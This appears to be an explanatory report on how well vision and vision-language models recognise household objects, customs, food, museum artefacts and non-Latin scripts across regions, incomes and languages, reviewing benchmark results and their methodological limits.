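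Accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for European photos as for African ones. As a result, the accuracy gap between the regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, the two regions improved at similar rates, and models with better ImageNet scores didn't tend to have smaller gaps.

For models good enough to be useful, it is fairer to say that the gap failed to shrink than that it tripled. ResNets, a standard family of classifiers, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street, only a little below the 17.0 points of the best CLIP model. The threefold increase is measured from a very weak model, which can't have a large gap because it gets most photos wrong wherever they come from.

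Newer results look somewhat better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracy on Dollar Street for three image encoders, all trained on images without captions. The oldest is at the top.

| Model | Low-income homes | High-income homes | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 points | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 points |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 points | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 points |
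| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 points | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 points |

Both gaps shrank with each model, so progress does not always widen them. The income gap narrowed in percentage points but grew slightly as a ratio. SEERv2 got 40.3% of the low-income photos and 13.4% of the high-income ones wrong, a ratio of 3.0, while DINOv3 got 30.4% and 9.1% wrong, a ratio of 3.3.

To improve cultural diversity, Google's developers followed the advice of Pouget and colleagues and trained SigLIP 2 on a mixture of English and multilingual data. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), the best version reached 95.7% accuracy on GeoDE and 57.2% on Dollar Street, counting only the model's first choice.

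SigLIP 2 barely narrowed the accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street. One mid-sized version had an overall accuracy of 55.2% and an income gap of 31.1 points, compared with 52.1% and 32.0 points for the original SigLIP of the same size. Model size had a slightly larger effect, with a gap of 33.3 points for the smallest version of SigLIP 2 and about 28 for the largest. Richards and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models, but their estimates were too uncertain to show a clear trend.

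More training data of the same kind also has a limited effect. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of different image-text pairs from one billion to 100 billion, without increasing the total amount of training, their largest model's error rate on Dollar Street fell from 50.0% to 47.4%. By fitting curves to the results, they estimated that the error would level off at about 44% with unlimited training for all three dataset sizes.

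The same model had an error rate of only 4.8% on GeoDE, so it seems unlikely that it fails to recognize almost half of the world's household goods. GeoDE is easier because it has fewer categories, but Dollar Street's labels probably explain much of the difference. If a photo of a clay pot is labelled "refrigerator", a model that correctly names the pot will be marked wrong, however much data it learns from. Richards and colleagues raised one classifier's accuracy on Dollar Street from 23% to 77% by retraining only its last layer on photos from the same collection, which presumably taught it how Dollar Street labels objects as well as what they look like. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how much these models can recognize. The labels also affect the income gap, though the GeoDE results suggest that better labels would not remove the regional gap.

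*STAMP* (September 2026) again found that better models don't improve most on photos from poor households. It presents a method for predicting how well a model will do on unfamiliar images, and tests it partly on 1,600 Dollar Street photos. The models the method rated highest were more accurate at every income level, but they gained more points on photos from higher-income homes. The sample's incomes ran from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it leaves out the poorest homes, where DeVries and colleagues had found the lowest accuracy.

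These results are for classifiers and image encoders. The large vision-language models that people now use to ask about their photos may have a smaller gap. *CultureVLM* (2025) tested several such models on questions about images from more than 100 countries. GPT-4o answered 88.7% correctly for Africa and 90.9% for Europe, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84.9% and 88.1%. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, answered 55.6% correctly for Africa and 53.8% for Asia, compared with 63.3% for the Americas. All three models are now old, and their successors would probably do better.

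These questions cover cultural subjects rather than household goods, and many test knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4o did worst on recognition questions, with 84.7% correct, compared with 96.2% on reasoning about a scene. The published results are broken down by continent, not by income. A model could have a two-point gap between Africa and Europe on such questions and still have a much larger one between a rich family's kitchen and a poor family's.

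## Recognising food, dress and customs

To name a household object, a model has to see it and find the right word, but with food, dress and customs it often also has to know what the thing is for or what it means to the people who use it. One question in the CulturalVQA test is about what the coral beads in a photo signify in Nigerian culture. The expected answer was royalty, but GPT-4o answered "coral beads", which names the item without giving its meaning.

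### Results by country

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, a set of 2,378 questions about photos from 11 countries. The photos came from web pages about each country's customs, and paid contributors who knew the culture wrote questions that insiders would find easy and outsiders hard. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4 judged whether their answers matched people's answers. Its judgments of GPT-4o's answers agreed with human judgments 79% of the time, so differences of a few points between countries mean little.

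| Country | InternVL 1.5 (open model) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 52.5% | 76.4% |
| Canada | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| India | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| United States | 71.4% | 66.8% |
| China | 53.0% | 65.2% |
| Germany | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Turkey | 41.4% | 59.9% |
| Iran | 30.4% | 57.4% |
| Ethiopia | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| Rwanda | 28.7% | 46.4% |
| Nigeria | 33.9% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o did better on Brazil and India than on the United States but worst on the three African countries, so its results don't divide simply between Western and non-Western countries. It also scored lower on Germany than on China, but that may be chance. All the German scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that Germany had only 39 questions. InternVL beat GPT-4o on the United States but was 30 points behind on Ethiopia.

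People also agreed less on the answers to some countries' questions. To estimate human performance, the researchers compared one person's answer with those of others who knew the same culture. The answers matched more than 80% of the time for Iran, but only 62% for Nigeria and 56% for Rwanda. Awal and colleagues attribute this partly to using countries as a stand-in for cultures. A Hausa speaker and a Yoruba speaker in Nigeria may have different names for the same dish, and the scoring can count that difference as an error. GPT-4o was more than 20 points behind people on Iran and only about 10 behind on Rwanda, although its raw score was higher for Iran.

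*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) covered more countries with an easier, multiple-choice format. Its 10,374 questions come from 30 countries, and each has four possible answers and appears in English and one of 31 local languages. Contributors wrote the questions about their own surroundings, and the researchers encouraged them to use their own photos, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. With English questions, GPT-4o got 75.4% right and LLaVA-1.5, the best open model tested, got 49.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

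LLaVA did better on questions about everyday life (58.9%) than on questions about food (45.4%). Romero and colleagues warn against reading too much into differences between countries, because contributors in some countries mostly asked for the name of a thing, while those in others asked questions that need deeper knowledge.

A large regional test followed in December 2025. Pranav, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Rice-VL*, compiled more than 28,000 questions about 7,000 photos from 11 South-East Asian countries. A language model marked each answer on three points, giving 0 or 1 for each:

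score = (matches the expected answer + fits the culture + names the right country / 2) / 3

The country counts for half because many customs are found in more than one country. All six models did worst on Timor-Leste. GPT-4o scored 0.26 there and 0.77 on Malaysia, while Claude 3 Opus scored 0.40 and 0.78.

Pranav and colleagues report that adding "This is a Southeast Asian setting" to the prompt improved the answers, with GPT-4o's score for Timor-Leste rising to 0.71. This result is doubtful because the published scores for this prompt go up to 0.87, while the formula allows a maximum of 0.83. GPT-4o's score for Thailand also fell from 0.72 to 0.49, which the researchers don't explain. The ranking of countries without the added sentence is more believable, since six quite different models all did worst on the same country.

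### Answering without the picture

Some of these questions can be answered without the photo. One in CulturalVQA asks for the name of the instrument a woman is using to prepare Ethiopian coffee, and anyone who knows about Ethiopian coffee could answer "jebena".

To test how common this was, Awal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions alone, with the name of the country, or with labels that Google Lens, an image search tool, had produced for the photo. GPT-4 did much better when it had the photo, so most of the test does depend on seeing it. For Brazil, however, the labels worked very well without the photo. Many of the Brazilian questions were probably about things that are easy to identify, which may be why GPT-4o scored highest there.

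Multiple-choice questions also help a model, because it can rule out unlikely options. When Romero and colleagues removed the options from the prompt, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 49.6% to about 30%. They still scored it by which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability, so 30% is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. They didn't run this test on GPT-4o.

The wording of multiple-choice options can also reveal the correct answer. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) asked models what people in photos of rituals and social occasions were thinking or feeling. The best model got 93.9% right, but the researchers suspect that models often picked the most positive-sounding description. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the occasion.

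### Seeing and knowing

Newer models do so well on ordinary food questions that these questions no longer distinguish between them. In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 587 dishes from a Chinese recipe site. The leading models got 94–97% right on standard four-option questions, such as matching a photo of a dish to its recipe.

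The models did far worse when they had to say which regional Chinese cuisine a dish belonged to, again with four options. GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 48.9%, and the best models reached only 56.1%. The majority vote of a group of people was right 69.0% of the time. People often disagreed, so some dishes may have no clear regional identity, at least in a photo.

Accuracy averaged 78% for Sichuan dishes, which are often red with chilli oil, and 19% for Anhui dishes, which is worse than guessing. This gap of about 60 points within one country is larger than the 33-point gap between GPT-4o's best and worst countries on CulturalVQA. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, and some cuisines had few dishes, but a single score for China can hide large differences between its regional cuisines.

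Next, Zeng and colleagues replaced the photos with the names of the dishes, after removing any words that gave away the region. All three models tested did better. They evidently contained information about where many of the dishes came from but couldn't retrieve it from the photos.

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for customs. Its test has 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, and the pictures in each pair differ in one detail that matters locally. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi carp in one picture and three in the other. Four is unlucky in Japan because the word sounds like the word for death. The model has to classify the behaviour in each picture as meaningful, offensive or neutral in the given country, and it scores only if it gets both pictures right. Guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

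The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced the pictures with words.

| Test | Model | Picture only | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Chinese cuisine | GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Regional Chinese cuisine | Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| Regional Chinese cuisine | Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Customs (both pictures right) | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| Customs (both pictures right) | GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% |

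The comparison makes the models' vision look somewhat worse than it is. A written description such as "chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" gives the model the detail that matters, whereas in a picture the model has to pick it out from everything else. A dish's name may also reveal more about its origin than any photo could, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how well people do with names alone. But even with a description, GPT-5.2 got fewer than half of the pairs right, so the models also either didn't know the customs well enough or couldn't apply what they knew.

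A common objection to cultural tests is that they measure knowledge of trivia rather than understanding. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms, where a model may correctly name the flower and the technique but fail to recognise the blossoms as a symbol of resilience. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, does not cover values, norms or rituals, as its developers acknowledge.

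The pairs in NormViz only partly answer this objection. They require a judgement about behaviour, but the behaviour has to be visible in a still picture and simple enough to label. People from each country checked 8,456 candidate pairs, and the researchers kept only those with acceptable pictures and majority agreement on the labels. The remaining pairs probably show the most rule-like part of each culture. AI also generated or edited about 93% of the pictures, and the models tested in detail did worst on the few real photos, so their scores on ordinary photos of the same customs could be lower.

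### The language of the question

In CVQA, the open models did worse when questions about a culture were asked in the local language instead of English. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 49.6% in English to 35.5% in local languages. For Mongolia it fell from 40% to 27.6%, close to guessing. The commercial models' accuracy changed little. GPT-4o went from 75.4% to 74.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 66.9% to 68.5%.

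Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, found the same divide with about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in English and in the African languages, while the open models did worse in the African languages. Some of the smaller open models got almost nothing right when they had no answer options to choose from. Models also did worse in these languages than in English on tests of general knowledge and simple reasoning without pictures, so at least part of the problem is the language rather than the culture.

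A model's preference for English can outweigh what the picture shows. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between a correct caption in one of 13 languages other than English and a wrong caption in English. Most models tended to prefer the English caption.

Changing the prompt language can lower performance, by an amount that depends on the task and the language. *M4-RAG* (2025) reports that switching from English usually lowers performance by 1–2% in languages with plenty of training data, and by more in others. In *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026), a test of Bengali culture, GPT-4.1-mini described photos as well in Hindi as in Bengali but answered specific questions less well in Hindi. A system that describes a photo fluently in the user's language may therefore still get the details wrong.

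A low score in a local language could mean that the model knows little about the culture or that it handles the language badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two, using text alone. They gave about 80 models two sets of questions in English and in 13 other languages. One set was about local culture and the other was culturally neutral. The neutral questions show how much a model loses through weaker language skills, and subtracting that loss leaves the effect of language on access to local knowledge:

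knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, neutral questions)

The scores are on a scale where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. For Telugu and Nepali, the models did worse in the local language on both sets, by 0.27 on cultural questions and 1.22 on neutral ones. The knowledge gap is the cultural difference minus the neutral one, −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95, in favour of the local language. This gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations.

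Translation may explain some of this. The cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English, while the neutral ones came from a test translated from English. Each set may therefore be slightly easier in its original language, which would enlarge the knowledge gap. Even so, a model's failure on a question in Telugu doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge.

The language of the training text also affects how a model interprets pictures. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built two vision-language models that shared CLIP's image encoder and training pictures. One used Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English, and the other used Baichuan 2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The researchers divided each model's accuracy on Western questions by its accuracy on Chinese ones, so a ratio of 1 means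 equal accuracy. When they asked in Chinese, the ratio was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan 2.

Asking in Chinese instead of English lowered the ratio from 1.45 to 1.17 with Baichuan 2 but made little difference with Llama 2. Similarly, asking existing models in Chinese reduced the Western advantage in only 15 of 30 comparisons. Adding Chinese captions when training on pictures had no consistent effect on factual questions. Better captions may therefore not be enough if the language model was trained on little text from the culture.

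The ratios probably exaggerate the bias, because the Western questions came from a test about ordinary photos, while the Chinese ones came from CVQA, whose contributors set out to ask about local culture. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because both answered the same questions.

For paintings, the researchers asked the models which emotion a picture evokes and compared the answers with those of English and Chinese speakers. On this task, even when the question was in English, the model trained on more Chinese text favoured the English speakers' choices less than the Llama 2 version did, with a ratio of 1.98 compared with 2.20.

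### Typical mistakes

Sometimes a model's answer is true but too general. Awal and colleagues told their contributors to write "naan" and not "Indian bread", so a model that answers "Indian bread" may get no credit. Whether it should get credit depends on who is asking, because that answer is useful to someone who doesn't know the food but not to an Indian family, who could already guess that much.

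In other cases, the model picks the nearest Western equivalent. Asked what kind of glass Turkish people use for the drink in a photo, GPT-4o answered "tulip glass" instead of "slim-waisted glass". Awal and colleagues say the model confused it with a beer glass, but English speakers often call Turkish tea glasses tulip-shaped, so the answer may have been right. The English-only model mentioned earlier made a clearer mistake when it identified Iran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower.

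A model may also mistake an object for one from a neighbouring culture. GPT-4o identified a figure of Garuda, the bird-like being of Hindu and Buddhist tradition, as a Tibetan snow lion. Such errors are hard to judge when neighbouring cultures share a tradition. Garuda is on the national emblems of both Thailand and Indonesia, so a picture of Garuda may not show which country it comes from.

Awal and colleagues give examples of mistakes but don't count them by type. Zeng and colleagues counted how often models confused a Chinese cuisine with a closely related one, such as Sichuan with Hunan. Depending on the model, 10–22% of the errors were within a related group, compared with about 18% expected from random guessing. When models misidentify a Chinese cuisine, then, they don't seem to favour closely related ones.

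## Identifying the origin of museum objects

The tests in the previous section covered living cultures, so researchers could ask members of those cultures for the right answers. With a museum object, the question is usually who made it, where and when, and often nobody alive can say for certain.

Curators use an object's origin to catalogue and exhibit it. Origin also affects how much the object is worth and whether a museum returns it to the community it came from. Vision-language models now tag and describe objects for museum collections, often for readers who will never see the objects in person. If a model labels a Vietnamese bowl as Chinese, someone who searches the collection for Vietnamese work may never find it.

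### Testing models against catalogue records

*Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met) and the Getty in Los Angeles. The set contains 50 objects for each combination of four regions (the Americas, the ancient Mediterranean, East Asia and Europe) and four types (ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture), except East Asian sculpture, for which the researchers found too few suitable pieces.

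Each model received only images of the object and had to fill in five free-text fields: title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. Most were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged whether each answer was compatible with the museum's record. The researchers chose it from four candidates because it agreed best with human annotators on a sample of answers. In the full test it agreed with people on 88% of 3,187 answers, about as often as the annotators had agreed with each other. It still made some odd mistakes, such as rejecting "Amsterdam" as the place of origin of a Dutch painting because the record gave only the country.

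The models got between 36% and 50% of the fields right on average, but all five fields right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. Culture was the easiest field, with scores from 44% to 65%. Titles were hard because a reasonable description can differ from the museum's name for a piece. For example, Pixtral-12B called a Roman statue "Standing Female Figure", while the museum's record has "Statue of a Muse". Excluding titles, the models got the other four fields right for 7% to 17% of the objects.

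The scores for naming the maker are misleadingly high. The records list the maker of 201 objects as unknown. Another 126 objects have no entry for the maker, and for these the judge accepted any answer that expressed uncertainty. A model could score well by often answering "unknown". GPT-5.4-mini was marked correct on 39% of all objects, but on only 13% of the 423 with a named maker.

The models used the images. When the researchers gave two of them only the museum's name and the object's title, their scores for culture, period and origin fell by 13 to 32 points.

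Right answers also tended to occur together. If getting one field right had no connection with getting the others right, one could multiply GPT-5.4-mini's scores for the five fields to predict how often it would get them all:

0.349 × 0.591 × 0.503 × 0.511 × 0.391 ≈ 2.1%

The actual figure was 7.9%. A simple explanation is that the fields depend on each other. A model that identifies a vase as ancient Greek will usually get the place right too, and probably the rough date. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models know a few objects as a whole and succeed on those, but recall of particular objects can't explain much of the result. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini whether it recognized the specific object in each photo, it answered yes for 16 of the 750, and they could verify only 3 of those answers.

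### Style mistaken for origin

One of the objects is a butter pat, a small dish for a portion of butter, which the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, made in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified it as eighteenth-century European work, Qwen-VL-Max as Japanese and Pixtral-12B as Chinese. The models did no better with a mid-nineteenth-century American celery vase, which they variously attributed to a Dutch Delftware workshop, Wedgwood and Staffordshire.

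Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to identify an object's origin by the style it resembles rather than by who made it. This mistake is easy to make because styles spread through trade and imitation, so an American vase can look Dutch. The study has no human baseline, so it isn't clear how often a curator with only a photo would make the same mistake.

Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the Union Porcelain Works as the maker of a compote, a stemmed dish for fruit, but gave the dish's culture as Neoclassical European, its origin as France or Germany, and a date that was too early. The Union Porcelain Works was an American company, so its name alone should have been enough to identify the culture and country. The researchers take this as a sign that models can detect the relevant details and have learned the relevant facts but fail to combine them.

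They also point out that 84% of the correct answers for creator came with a mistake in at least one other field. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure includes correct answers of "unknown" and the mistake was sometimes only in the title. The models also got all five fields right for just 6% of objects overall, so most correct creator answers were bound to come with some error. It remains unknown how often a model names the right factory but the wrong country.

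The scores for different regions give better support to the idea that models judge by style. American workshops often followed European fashions, so an American object's style should indicate roughly when it was made, even if it is misleading about where. Models that judge by style should therefore be better at dating American objects than at naming their culture, and all nine models were. For example, GPT-4.1-mini got the period right for 65% of the objects from the Americas and the culture right for 43%. For European objects, its scores were much closer, at 64% for period and 60% for culture. Seven of the nine models did better on culture than on period for European objects.

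### Results by region

The same team looked at regional differences again in *Polytropos* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They showed GPT-4.1-mini one photo of each of 374 of the 750 objects and asked only for the culture. The table compares the results with those from the earlier test, in which the model had to fill in all five fields. The last column gives the lowest and highest culture scores among the nine models on the full set of objects.

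| Region | GPT-4.1-mini, asked only for culture | GPT-4.1-mini, asked for five fields | Nine models, all 750 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 80% | 81% | 55–84% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 56% | 61% | 48–69% |
| Europe | 55% | 54% | 44–67% |
| Americas | 25% | 41% | 23–51% |

Greater familiarity with Western culture would not explain why the models did best on East Asian objects, and their low score on the Americas is even harder to explain that way. The museums list 99 of the 100 objects in the Americas group as "American" and one as Mexican, so the group is not the collection of Maya vessels or Andean metalwork that readers might expect. The examples with known makers come from companies in the United States. The models were therefore worst at recognizing work from a Western country that also supplies a large share of their training photos.

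In the earlier test, all nine models had their highest culture scores on East Asia and their lowest on the Americas. The size of the gap between the two regions depends on the prompt, however. When GPT-4.1-mini had to give all five fields, it recognized 41 of the 100 objects from the Americas instead of 25, while its scores for the other regions changed by five points or less. The change was greatest for paintings, where it went from 4 right out of 25 to 13.

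The wording of the shorter prompt may be the reason. With that prompt, models had to identify the object's "cultural affiliation, production tradition, or stylistic culture". A model that answers "European Rococo" for an American object in that style has arguably followed the prompt, even though the judge marks the answer wrong. The wording therefore probably accounts for some of the 55-point gap between East Asia and the Americas.

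East Asian objects may also be easier to place because there are fewer possible answers, largely regardless of what a model has learned about them. A judge would accept "Chinese" for a Chinese bowl of almost any period, and there are only a few East Asian countries to choose from, whereas European objects require a choice among many countries with closely related styles. CLIP did relatively poorly on GeoDE's East Asian household photos, so it seems that a model can easily place a culture's traditional art but still have trouble recognizing household objects such as stoves.

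Neither study provides evidence on how Western objects compare with non-Western objects from outside East Asia. They have no group for Africa, South Asia, the Islamic world or Oceania, and include almost nothing from Latin America or the Indigenous peoples of the United States.

*Polytropos* mainly tested how much of an object a model's description preserves. Five models wrote museum-style descriptions, and an image generator drew each object from the text alone. GPT-4.1-mini then guessed each object's culture from the drawing. Its guesses matched the museum's record for 55% to 59% of the drawings, compared with 52% of the original photos. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions make objects seem more typical of their culture than they are.

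This is plausible, but the increase was statistically clear for only two of the five models. The models also had catalogue information, which listed the recorded culture for 328 of the original 750 objects, so some descriptions given to the image generator may have included the culture. Even with this help, GPT-4.1-mini recognized only 33% of the drawings of objects from the Americas, compared with 86% for East Asia.

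Individual errors show how a description can rely on a typical style instead of the facts about an object. One description placed a set of Chinese stone panels in the tradition of scholars' painting and called them ink on stone. According to the account the researchers had, the patterns were natural, and people had only selected and mounted the stone.

### Cultural anachronism

Models can also interpret historical objects through concepts, materials or cultural ideas that don't fit their period, a tendency that Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026) call cultural anachronism in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. One of their examples is a description of a sculpture from the third century BCE in terms from nineteenth-century European art.

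The TAB-VLM test has 600 multiple-choice questions and draws on 1,600 Indian objects from prehistory to modern times. GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models tested, answered 58.7% of the questions correctly.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the materials that were not available when the object was new | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| Name the object's period | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Find the one object of four from a different period | 57.1% | 25.0% |
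| Choose the techniques that were available | 56.0% | 6.3% |
| Find the three objects of five from the same period | 45.2% | 10.0% |
| Put four objects in chronological order | 37.2% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.2 did best on the question about materials, which comes closest to the definition of anachronism. Some of the wrong materials were easy to spot, such as plastic for an ancient object. The other tasks mostly test whether a model can date things. Because the models chose from given options, the results don't show how often they would introduce anachronisms when describing an object freely.

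Some of the errors resemble the mistakes about American porcelain, because in both cases models relied on a visible feature that often accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. Here the feature was wear. Models tended to treat worn objects as older, whatever their real age. For example, GPT-5.2 dated a well-preserved Bronze Age seal later than a weathered sculpture from the Classical period, which began more than 1,500 years after the Bronze Age ended.

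Ranjan and colleagues argue that the main problem is comparing objects across periods, not a lack of knowledge about India. They examined 96 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and attributed 60 to failed comparisons and 28 to missing knowledge. But their breakdown by task doesn't match these totals. Each of the six tasks had 16 errors, so the percentages in the breakdown give about 38 failed comparisons and 46 cases of missing knowledge. If the breakdown is correct, missing knowledge was the more common cause.

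A small pilot also used 84 Western objects from the Cleveland Museum of Art, ranging from Greek and Roman to modern European. GPT-4o named the right period for 67.9% of the Western objects and 60.3% of the Indian ones. The gap was wider for materials, where it scored 97.6% on the Western objects and 85.3% on the Indian ones.

With so few questions, the 7.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 12.3-point difference is probably real, but it may not reflect knowledge of the two cultures. The researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty, and the wrong options may have been easier to rule out for the Western objects.

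The pilot suggests a Western advantage, which is compatible with the low scores for American objects in the other two studies because the pilot's Western objects were European and its questions were about periods and materials. A model could answer questions about European art history more accurately than questions about Indian art history and still mistake an American dish for a French one. Being better at recognizing European styles might even make that mistake more likely.

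Models also make anachronistic errors about Western art. Yu and colleagues, whose test covers art critiques, describe a model that applied the conventions of vanitas painting, a type of still life about death and the passing of time, to an earlier still life. Other errors involved neighbouring traditions, such as Persian and Mughal miniatures.

One study tested larger models than most others in this section, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on art from seven traditions. A program checked each model's critiques for concepts that experts had listed for the tradition. All the models covered far fewer of the concepts about symbolism, history and aesthetics than of those about appearance and technique, with gaps of 31 to 40 points. The pattern was similar in every tradition, so the models also have trouble interpreting Western art. Counting keywords probably exaggerates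 the gap, since a critique can be sound without mentioning every concept. The experts' own critiques also covered fewer of the interpretive concepts.

### Chinese art and imitations

A model can recognize what a work shows and still have trouble dating it. *CARTBENCH* (2026) contains 14,421 questions about 1,589 works from the Palace Museum in Beijing. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, got 84% right overall, but only 56% when it had to infer a work's period from its style. GPT-5-mini got 79% right overall and 46% when inferring period from style.

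Qwen's developers trained it to work well in both Chinese and English, and its advantage over GPT-5-mini was largest on the questions about period. This fits the evidence in the previous section that the language of the training text affects how accurately a model answers questions about a culture. But the two models also differ in size and in many other ways, so language may not explain the advantage.

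Imitations are the hardest test for a system that judges by style, because they are made to reproduce another artist's style. They are common in Chinese painting, which has a long history of copying. For *CARTBENCH*, art specialists put together ten pairs, each with a genuine work and a similar-looking imitation, and models had to pick the genuine one. The best models got six right and several got four, while guessing would average five. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models, but the results are no evidence that any of them can do the task. According to a preliminary analysis by experts, the models gave too much weight to inscriptions, seals and fine detail, and too little to whether the brushwork was consistent across the picture.

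### Museum records as the answer key

All of these accuracy scores depend on how reliable the museums' records are. In *Pothen*, the annotators were three of the researchers, who had no specialist training in the traditions involved. They compared the models' answers with the catalogue, so the scores measure agreement with two American museums, not whether the answers are true. Jiang and colleagues warn that such records can contain uncertain attributions, gaps in an object's history and outdated terms. A model may therefore be marked wrong for a plausible answer, or right for repeating a curator's mistake.

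This matters little for the butter pat, which has a known manufacturer, but more for objects that reached a museum without a documented place of origin. The place of origin is blank in the Met and Getty records for 114 of the 750 objects. When a community claims such an object, the dispute may be about its origin, and a model that agrees with the museum's catalogue adds no independent evidence.

Most of the models in these studies are small or already old, and larger recent ones would probably score higher. Better models would still be limited by photos, which do not show every fact about an object's origin. Experts can also consult sale records, excavation reports and the object itself. Jiang and colleagues recommend that museums treat a model's answers as suggestions for qualified staff to check, and that nobody use them to decide what an object is worth, who owns it or whether it should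 be returned.

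## How a machine reads text, and what different scripts demand of it

A printed page usually has one correct transcription. To produce it, software has to find the text, work out its reading order and identify its characters. English print makes this fairly easy because its letters sit side by side on level lines, with spaces between words. Many other scripts lack at least one of these features.

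### Finding the text and putting it in order

*From Zero to OCR* (Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz, 2026) describes an OCR system for Kashmiri whose separate stages make the process easy to follow. About 6.8 million people in India speak Kashmiri, and its books use an extended Arabic alphabet. In October 2026, none of six widely used OCR products supported the language.

The system first turns the page into black and white and counts the dark pixels in each row. Rows between lines of text have few dark pixels, so it cuts the page there. A second program draws a box around each word, and a third transcribes the words. The system then sorts the words from right to left and the lines from top to bottom.

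This way of finding lines assumes that they run horizontally. Vertical Japanese and traditional Mongolian both run down the page in columns, which start from the right in Japanese and from the left in Mongolian. The software that Kargaran and colleagues used to make their test images couldn't set text vertically, so they laid the Mongolian on its side, and models most often answered in Arabic letters. Because the text was sideways, this result is weak evidence of how the models would handle a real Mongolian page.

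Columns also cause trouble in horizontal scripts. *From Press to Pixels* (2025) notes that Urdu newspapers crowd several articles and columns onto a page. A program that reads straight across two columns can get every letter right and still produce nonsense.

Reading direction can change within a line. Persian runs from right to left, but Latin words and numbers inside a Persian sentence run from left to right. A program that read the whole line from the right would turn "GPT-4" into "4-TPG". Scripts can also change within a line. Cambodian invoices may mix Khmer and English in a single field, according to *Do MLLMs Really Understand Low-Resource Khmer Documents?* (2026), so a program can't safely choose one script for the whole page.

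Drawing boxes around words works best when the words are separated by spaces. Thai normally has no spaces between words, and the letters ตากลม can mean "round eyes" (ตา กลม) or "exposed to the wind" (ตาก ลม). A recogniser can transcribe the letters without choosing between these readings, so the missing spaces matter more to software that later searches the text or reads it aloud. The missing spaces also make it hard to count how many words the recogniser got wrong. Moe and Roald (2026) point out in *Stringalign* that the usual rules for splitting text into words don't work well for many Asian languages.

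Kashmiri has spaces between words, but its books use Nastaliq, the sloping style also used for Urdu. Each word descends from upper right to lower left, so neighbouring words overlap. When Iqbal and colleagues fitted boxes tightly around the words, the character error rate (CER) was 37.0%. Adding a margin at the sides lowered it to 26.4%, and adding one above and below as well lowered it to 18.5%. The tight boxes had cut off small marks that distinguish one Kashmiri word from another.

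The overlap also made the program draw several boxes around the same word. Stricter settings for discarding duplicates reduced the error rate on whole test pages from 19.5% to 10.0%, without any change to the part that recognises characters.

### Turning shapes into characters

Early OCR programs cut out each letter and compared it with stored templates. This suits printed English but not Arabic, where most letters join their neighbours and change shape depending on their position. According to *Persian Pixel* (Mahdi and Malik, 2026), the 32 letters of the Persian alphabet, which extends the Arabic one, have well over a hundred shapes. Cutting Urdu text into letters often produces many errors, and *Exploration of Deep Learning Based Recognition for Urdu Text* (2025) describes how most researchers moved to methods that skip this step.

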